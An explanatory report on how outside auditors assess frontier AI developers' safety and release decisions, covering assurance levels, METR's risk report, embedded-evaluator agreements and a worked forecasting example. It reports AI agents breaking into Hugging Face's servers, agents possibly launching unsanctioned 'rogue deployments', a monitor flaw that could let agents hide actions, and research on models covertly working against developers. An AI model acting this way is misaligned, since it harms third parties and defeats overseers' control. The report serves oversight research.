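# The limits of external auditing of frontier AI developers' safety and release decisions

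## What does an outside audit of an AI developer examine?

In an external audit of an AI developer, an independent party checks what the company claims, builds or does against some standard, using information that the public cannot see. This report is about frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) whose models are among the most capable in existence.

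Most of what outsiders know about the safety of these models comes from the developers themselves, often in a "system card", a report that a company publishes with a new model. In 2026, demand for outside scrutiny grew after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected. At the end of September, executives of six companies signed a White House document voluntarily promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. What that auditor should do is unsettled. Two weeks earlier, Krywko had reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed proposal, but several of its 48 authors come from organisations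 that would do the auditing, so they may have an interest in calling for more of it.

### One model, from training to release

A developer trains a large model over weeks or months and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. It makes a safety decision before training starts, when it decides to build a model of a particular size on particular data and whether to pause midway to check for dangerous abilities.

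During and after training, staff run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations test for abilities, such as hacking or knowledge that would help someone build a bioweapon. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for.

How the company responds to the results depends on its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it measures and what it will do at given levels of capability. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes the usual procedure in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Internal teams test whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as substantial help with making biological weapons. If it does, they add safeguards, test whether these work, and judge whether the remaining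 risk is acceptable for more training or for deployment. A person or a committee has to make that last judgement, using the tests as evidence.

The company's own engineers may be using the model well before any customer does. This is internal deployment, and it brings its own decisions: which staff get the model, which systems it may touch, what it may do unsupervised, who reads the logs. Internal tools can have broader permissions than the public product. Outside testers have mostly missed this stage. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that third parties have mainly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risk depends on how developers use and govern the models internally. (Hence their case for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for weeks or months.)

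The developer then makes the release decision, which covers whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make the model available. It can open the model to everyone, give it to a few vetted customers, hold it back for more work, or shelve it. After launch, the developer may also connect the model to a new tool, relax a filter or change which users reach which version, sometimes without announcing it. Brundage and colleagues warn that such modest changes can materially alter how easily someone could misuse the model.

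### Four different things an outsider may check

An outside auditor may examine what the model does. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, did this with OpenAI's Astra before its public release.

A different kind of audit checks whether the developer's statements are true. In November 2026 Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, agreed to assess four claims at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the claims. One is that training did not give models an incentive to work covertly against their developers' intentions. Another is that no model has attempted this during internal use. Each claim is either true or false, but a team of six may need several months to find out which.

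An outside auditor may also check whether the developer followed its own safety framework, including whether it ran the tests it had promised and whether the required people approved the release beforehand or someone filled in the approval form afterward.

An outsider may also assess decision quality, which is whether the company chose well among the options it had, given what it knew at the time. This is distinct from how things turned out.

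In a hypothetical case, a developer promises in its framework that any model scoring 60 or more on a laboratory virology test will be released only with a special filter. Its new model scores 52. An outside laboratory repeats the test and gets 51, so the model performs as the company thought. The company publishes its score and says that outsiders spent three weeks on the model, and both statements are true. The score is under the threshold, the release committee met, and its minutes are in order, so the company followed its framework. It then releases the model to everyone.

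Now suppose the committee could also have waited six weeks and fitted the filter anyway. Its best estimate was that waiting would reduce the chance of a serious attack with the model's help from 2% to 1%. If *H* is the harm from an attack and *D* is the harm from the delay, waiting is the better choice when 0.01 × *H* is greater than *D*, which means the attack would be more than a hundred times as bad as the delay. The harm from the delay includes customers going without a useful product and perhaps a rival with weaker safeguards releasing first. The framework doesn't set the ratio of *H* to *D*. An auditor who read every page would learn what the committee believed about the ratio, but would still need to form their own view of it.

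Observing the outcome would hardly help, because on these numbers the chance of no attack is 98% if the company releases at once and 99% if it waits.

People don't agree on a better standard than the company's own threshold of 60, so the auditor can't simply hold the company to one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among the unsolved questions how to get developers to apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. So even if the invented company is honest and follows its own rules, and its model behaves exactly as described, it remains unclear whether the company should have released the model on that Tuesday.

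In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, an outsider traces the developer's reasoning from test results to the deployment decision and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. This can catch a bad argument, but it examines only the case for the option the company chose. A sound case for releasing a model in March, for example, does not show that releasing it in April would have been worse.

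### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish three terms that people in the field often use interchangeably. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run. They use evaluation more broadly than in the everyday usage above, to cover any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. They call anything that involves verification, evaluation or both an assessment.

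An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines evidence about an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. In a frontier AI audit, the auditor must also be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. A university group that tests a public chatbot is assessing it but not auditing it, because the group lacks that access.

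These definitions fit the invented release up to a point. The auditor evaluates the model, verifies the published score and the three weeks of outside testing, and compares the company's conduct with its framework. Judging the decision to release on that Tuesday would also count as an evaluation "against relevant standards" if a relevant standard had been written. Brundage and colleagues concede that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists for such audits.

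### How sure can the auditor be?

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, one after three weeks of sending questions to a model and the other after two years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings warrant. The levels differ partly in how much access the auditor has to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine everything, including the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

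| Level | Duration | Main access | Confidence | What can still escape the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; organisation chart, written statements from the company, a few interviews | No glaring problems found, but the auditor relies heavily on the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
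| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff across several departments | Conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Conclusions are highly likely to be true | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
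| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Conclusions hold even against a company that takes every chance to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

They recommend that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 now and that the few companies with the most advanced systems aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels, though they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if substantial funding arrived soon.

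The ladder measures how hard it would be for an error or a lie to get past the auditor. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. But a company that made a poor decision openly and kept excellent records could still pass at AAL-4. The sample conclusions that Brundage and colleagues attach to the levels fit this reading, because no auditor in them says that the company was right to release. At AAL-1, the auditor found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. The samples for AAL-3 and AAL-4 concern hidden training runs and compliance with agreed restrictions.

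They are only samples. The paper also calls for major training runs, releases and incidents to trigger reviews of whether the company had its controls in place and whether its "risk decisions were appropriate". The criteria for "appropriate" would have to come from regulation, industry practice, the company's own commitments or experts.

### Looking at how a company decides

An audit can reach a correct conclusion about one system that doesn't hold for the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a developer may have a well-guarded public product and a more dangerous internal model that the auditor never saw. They want auditors to assess the company as a whole, examining its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together.

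The paper treats the way a company makes safety decisions as part of governance, and proposes that auditors see more of it at higher levels of assurance. At AAL-1, the auditor reads documents the company provides and asks key staff who reports to whom. At AAL-2, the auditor reviews release checklists, decision records and logs of the concerns staff escalated, and interviews people in safety, security, policy and product teams to learn how decisions are made in practice. At AAL-3, the auditor reviews major decisions as they happen, including any exceptions to safety rules, and has continuous access to internal communications about safety. The paper's longer list of possible sources includes board minutes, approval emails, meeting attendance, interviews with directors and casual conversations with employees.

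Auditors examine governance partly to judge how far to trust everything else they are shown. Their trust in a risk assessment, for example, depends on who wrote it and what the writers stood to gain from a reassuring answer. Auditors also need interviews because they can be given more documents than they can use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily."

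### Who does the checking

The outside assessors are a small and mixed group. Nonprofits do much of the specialist work, including METR, which tests how capable and autonomous models are, SecureBio, which covers biology, and Transluce. Governments have their own bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff, and the smaller US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The rest are commercial firms. Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists Goodfire, a company that analyses the internals of models, among the four assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialised workforce is probably a few hundred people. Full independence is hard to find in so small a field. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies,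 and METR has disclosed that its need for access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Whether the law should require outside assessments is also under debate, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) counts three US states that have already laid the groundwork.

Much of the debate about outside auditors concerns whether they should get more time, more documents and more conversations with staff. Deeper access helps an auditor catch a false statement or a skipped test, but it may not help as much in judging whether a committee made a good decision. Suppose an auditor could see everything the decision-makers could see when they decided, including the files, data, models and discussions. Could that auditor tell whether they had decided well? If not, what can an audit of a release or safety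 decision honestly certify?

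## How much can outside evaluators see today?

Outside evaluators saw more inside frontier developers in 2026 than before, but they usually had only a few weeks to study a narrow question, and the companies decided much of what they could read and publish. A company could lift some of these restrictions immediately by granting more access, but other gaps in what evaluators can see would remain.

### METR's report on four companies

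METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents, which are AI systems that can work through a task on their own for a long time, inside their own companies. It covers the period from 16 February to 16 March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls it the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date, though this is METR's assessment of its own work.

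Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the raw chain of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). Each shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and the pace of progress. METR also used its own tests of public models, the companies' system cards, and the findings of a separate exercise at Anthropic in which outsiders had tried to defeat the company's internal monitoring.

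METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring.

METR assessed each company as a whole, so it could examine models that no customer had used, and it wants to repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a launch. This approach addresses internal deployment. But METR was examining what the agents could do, and an auditor of a safety decision would also need to know why the company had given its agents particular permissions and who inside the company had argued against it.

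METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. After that, METR wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. METR sent them a draft a week ahead as a courtesy and made small edits in response. This gave METR more editorial freedom than some earlier arrangements, under which it had needed a company's approval to publish at all.

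METR also acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave unannounced at any point before it approved the release of its information. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst monitoring had left after reading its private report, the public would have an accurate account of the other four but too favorable a view of the industry. METR doesn't suggest that this happened, but readers couldn't tell if it had.

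The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note. It assures readers that nothing important to its conclusions is missing beyond what it flagged. This is reassuring about rogue deployments, but much less so about other questions. For example, the name of the executive who widened an agent's permissions matters a lot for judging whether the company manages its risks well, even though it has no bearing on whether the agent could go rogue.

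METR also sometimes held back an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. METR says it made choices like these partly because it needs good working relationships with the people it assesses. One reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

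### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a hub for AI development. OpenAI allowed researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine its internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Their examination covered one company and one event, so it was much narrower than the four-company report.

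Three people did the work, two from METR and one from Redwood. They first had two days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days. If all three came every day, they spent 18 person-days on site.

The investigators didn't have enough time to read everything. They said there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote afterward that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

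As a hypothetical example, three people who each read one message a minute for eight hours a day could read 8,640 messages in six days. If an incident left 100,000 messages, that would be under 9% of them. They could have an AI system flag the important messages and read only those, but this would reveal only the system's false alarms, not the messages it had failed to flag. To find those, they would have to read a sample of the unflagged messages, and if only a few messages matter, a sample of ordinary size will probably contain none of them.

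Greenblatt also admitted to lacking "good approaches for understanding/overseeing the activity and aims of AI" when many agents work together. With a longer visit, the investigators could have read more of what the agents wrote, but they still wouldn't have had a method for working out what a large group of agents was trying to do.

Mother Jones concluded that METR's 26 August report was "not exactly a complete study". That's fair, although METR never claimed that it was. In METR's *Featured Research* list, the report's title begins with "Brief independent investigation".

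METR and Redwood also tried a deeper kind of access at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors the company's agents. Reuters reported the terms in October (*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, CNA). The researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

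METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. Someone who could only send the model questions from outside probably wouldn't have found that one. OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the evaluation, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and, unlike in some previous evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. The evaluators therefore saw more of the company's inner workings than usual, but their readers had less idea of what was missing. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how to evade a monitoring system would help anyone trying to do so. But disclosing that a passage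 had been removed would give an attacker little help, and the evaluators said they expected greater transparency next time.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. In it he pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

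An ordinary employee can search the company's messages, read its code, ask a colleague why a test was dropped, and follow an argument for weeks until somebody settles it, all without having to say in advance what they are looking for. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes giving outside evaluators comparable access. They could observe models during training, speak directly to staff and "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed". They could also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and look for blind spots. Of everything developers offered outsiders in 2026, this comes closest to full information about a decision.

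The first contract, announced on 18 September, went to Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty's staff will test the safeguards, try to make Anthropic's models misbehave and assess whether the models do what their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The deal isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to name more evaluators within weeks and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

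Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). That day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions, as listed in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that no frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator or has other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment depends on what the evaluator finds.

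Accenture has trouble meeting the condition about other business because it promotes Anthropic's tools to its clients. The objection holds even if everyone at Faculty is honest, because a harsh report could cost Accenture sales in another department, and the people writing the report would know that.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers have given it free use of their models. Anthropic said it was in talks for METR to take on part of the embedded work with METR's own money. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. The field has a few hundred specialists, so it would be hard to find an evaluator who has never done business with these companies or worked alongside their employees.

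OpenAI set out its own expectations for safety assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that they consisted of four areas and seven principles, and that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably between organisations. The first assessments examine how models behave during training and internal use, and whether safeguards would catch a problem. OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

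| Assessor | Subject | Extent | What and whom the team can reach | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; staff on an approved list | Two reports, subject to redactions, with an account of how these affect the conclusions |
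| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents; approved researchers | One report, subject to redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | That one run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | Findings, subject to redactions |
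| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | A continuing collaboration | The internals of models, through Goodfire's own software | Lessons and findings along the way; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's questions are the most ambitious. Besides assessing the two claims about training incentives and internal use, it will examine whether strong tests can provoke a model into subverting its developers' safeguards, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. It will do this in two stages and publish a report on each.

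Assessors would need extensive access to support the claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. One clear case would refute it, but to support it they would have to rule out attempts in records they never read. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no attempts, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%, assuming they would recognise an attempt when they saw one. If staff ran a million sessions that year, there could still have been nearly a thousand attempts. A larger sample with no attempts would lower that limit, and a reliable search of the whole archive that found none would lower it much further.

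OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, as Mother Jones points out. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Since the evidence for an unfavourable finding will often be confidential, readers may sometimes get a conclusion without the evidence for it. Apollo would at least be able to tell them that evidence was removed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

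Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. The team can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Such a list would help later auditors, because they can often tell from a refusal where the sensitive material is.

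Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in a model that hundreds of engineers are using, the public won't hear about it from Transluce. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives have failed to settle. A conscientious committee could do a lot with such a report, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done so.

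METR got less than it wanted. In October it had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour to establish the worst that a developer's agents could plausibly do. Evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as an example. There may be many such incidents. ITPro reported that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI that same week, alleges that Hugging Face was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

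METR will instead begin with a single reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and decides which searches and experiments to do. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less expansive than the proposal. The largest run is still a sensible place to start, and METR may find failures there that the company's tests missed. But if METR finds none, that would be little evidence about the company's other runs, and METR could not say how typical this one was.

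Goodfire's role looks more like helping OpenAI's engineers than checking on them. thezvi compares it to contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may be useful for safety, but an assessor whose main audience is the company's research staff is doing a different job from an auditor.

### What employees tell assessors

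Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it on the record or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

An engineer might tell an Apollo researcher that a team switched off part of the monitoring for a weekend to finish a training run on time. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish on that evidence. If there were no logs for that weekend, readers would learn at most that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

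The rule is defensible because employees misremember things, hear half a story or bear a grudge, and any careful auditor wants corroboration before publishing an accusation. But the auditor ordinarily decides how much corroboration is enough. Under this rule, OpenAI makes that decision whenever Apollo can find no other evidence of what an employee described.

That restriction only modestly limits a study of model behaviour, because models leave logs, but it would severely limit a study of how executives make decisions. Suppose the engineer had reported that a director said in a meeting that a six-week delay would lose the company a large customer. That remark could be the best evidence of why the company released a model when it did, yet there may be no record of it.

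Assessors also can't talk freely with staff. If employees who aren't on Apollo's approved list contact the assessors, the assessors have to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to complain about a manager has to accept that the company will probably hear of the conversation first. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, on the value of talking to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". By her reading, only two of the four teams may really talk to staff, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

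### The case against the agreements, and the replies

Critics mainly complain that what OpenAI delivered in November was not what it had promised in September. Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI keeps the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Tomek Korbak, who was a safety researcher at OpenAI until October, said that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

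Korbak's distinction seems logically right to me, because a team searching for something specific can answer the question it came with.

An employee who finds an unexpected problem can investigate it instead of the original question. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He is still glad the work is happening, because OpenAI invited these organisations voluntarily and he thinks it chose them well.

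OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

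Anthropic also says that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so OpenAI didn't make up this explanation. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is at least a start, and Transluce will use it to document its working conditions. But the lack of an industry standard can't explain why the November terms fall short of a promise Altman made in his own words two months earlier.

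The companies also worry that evaluators who work inside one developer could carry trade secrets to a rival, according to a Reuters article carried by CNA. This concern is serious because evaluators work with competing developers as part of the job, while an employee normally works for one at a time. METR has worked with four developers, and Accenture intends to serve several.

The worry justifies vetting, company devices and a waiting period before an evaluator moves to other work, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. It is a weaker reason to restrict conversations with staff when evaluators may read training data and source code. Access to Slack is harder to justify because a company's messages contain customer contracts, legal advice and details of employees' medical leave, and few employees can read all the messages. A company could still give evaluators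 access to the channels where staff discuss a particular model.

### The dismissals

The argument about staff contact intensified sharply around the start of October, when OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

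OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few specifics. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said that the misconduct went beyond this.

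The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

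Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They argued that if conduct that is normal one month can get someone fired the next, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

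The public evidence doesn't settle which account is true, but the firings could affect what evaluators learn in either case. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping an outside investigation. If OpenAI is right, three experienced employees, one of whom dealt with evaluators as part of his job, either didn't know what was allowed or knowingly went beyond it. Colleagues who saw this have reason to say less to the next assessor, even if they are on the approved list.

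Balesni also recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

### Which gaps would more access close?

More access would help most where the evidence exists but evaluators can't reach it. With more access and no new science, METR could use records of OpenAI's other training runs to compare them with the largest one, METR and Redwood could go back and check whether the patches work, Apollo could search more of the logs of internal use, and any of the teams could hear from employees the company hadn't thought to list.

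An evaluator with access to everything at OpenAI might still have to leave the internal-only models out of its public report. The evaluation would leave the company's board better informed, but it would help the public only if the evaluator also had the right to publish what it found, or at least to say what was missing.

More access could make the evaluator more dependent on the company. An organisation that has spent a year building trust and getting its staff vetted has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than one that tests a public chatbot, because the company can decline to renew access that it grants voluntarily. A legal right of access, or funding from a source that developers don't control, would reduce this dependence more than another month on site.

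Evaluators who have permission to open a record must still find it, understand it and check it against something else before it can serve as evidence. The Hugging Face investigators already had more material than they could read. To make use of the rest of the company's files, they would have needed more people and better tools for finding what matters.

The gap is still very wide for release decisions, where more access would close much of it. The first phase at OpenAI covers models, tests and monitors. Transluce is not due to receive information on how test results inform the company's release decisions until a follow-up of about eight weeks, which it and OpenAI intend for early 2027. An evaluator with an employee's access could also read the messages circulated before a release meeting and then attend the meeting.

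## Could an outsider who saw everything predict what a developer will decide?

If a developer let an auditor inspect every file and model and attend every meeting, which is more access than Altman promised in September, the auditor could predict the easy decisions. For example, a company with a harmless model and a launch date will almost certainly launch it. Close decisions are harder to predict, and forecasts of them would be the most useful.

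### What "everything" would include

Files and models are the easiest part to share. A company can give an auditor access to all of them, including test results, training data, code, messages, draft risk reports and the model itself. The auditor may struggle with the volume but can in principle learn whatever the staff could learn from them.

"Everything" might also include what the decision-makers think, especially how much risk they will accept. A company can give an auditor only partial evidence of this. An auditor can read the minutes and sit in on the meeting, but two executives may have agreed on the answer the evening before, and people may speak more carefully with an auditor in the room. A chief executive may not even know how much risk she would accept until she has to decide about a particular model and launch date, in which case even a willing company could not disclose it earlier.

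A decision can also depend on events that haven't happened yet. If a rival releases a similar model the day before the committee meets, the committee may decide differently. Nobody at the company knows earlier that week whether this will happen, so nobody can tell an auditor who is trying to predict the decision. Someone who reviews the decision a month later will know whether it did.

### A committee with an unknown tolerance for risk

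A hypothetical committee estimates the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and releases the model if that estimate is below the highest risk it will tolerate. An auditor who has read all the files knows that the estimate is 0.8%. She knows only that the committee's tolerance lies between 0.5% and 1.5%, with every value in that range equally likely.

The committee will release the model if its tolerance is above 0.8%. The values from 0.8% to 1.5% make up 0.7 of the 1 percentage point in the range, so the chance of release is 70%.

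Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. A perfect score is 0. If the auditor says 70% and the committee releases the model, she scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If the committee holds it back, she scores 0.7² = 0.49. Her expected score is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

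Given what the auditor knows, no forecast has a better expected score than her 70%. Someone who has read nothing and says 50% will score 0.25 whatever the developer decides. The auditor has read every file in the company, and her expected score is only 0.04 better. If she said 100% instead of 70%, her expected score would be 0.30, which is worse than the score for saying 50%.

Her accuracy depends on where the estimate falls. At 0.4% she could be sure of a release, and at 1% she would be no better than the coin. More tests of the model wouldn't help, because she already knows the committee's estimate.

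Past decisions would help somewhat. If the committee released an earlier model at 0.7%, its tolerance must be above that, and the chance of release this time rises to 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 87.5%. Her expected score improves to about 0.11. But this assumes the tolerance hasn't changed, and it may have if the company has since replaced its chief executive or lost a large customer.

Now suppose she learns the committee's exact tolerance. It is 0.7%, but the committee would accept 1% if a rival released a comparable model first, and everyone agrees that the chance of this is 40%. The committee will release its model only if the rival does, so her best forecast is 40%. Her expected score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 she would get by forecasting 50%, even though she knows exactly how the committee will decide in either case.

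### Anthropic's promise to pause

Written rules might remove this uncertainty. If a company publishes the conditions under which it will stop, an outsider can read them instead of guessing how much risk it will tolerate. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a good test because it was the first such policy, it contained a promise to pause, and Anthropic has published every version.

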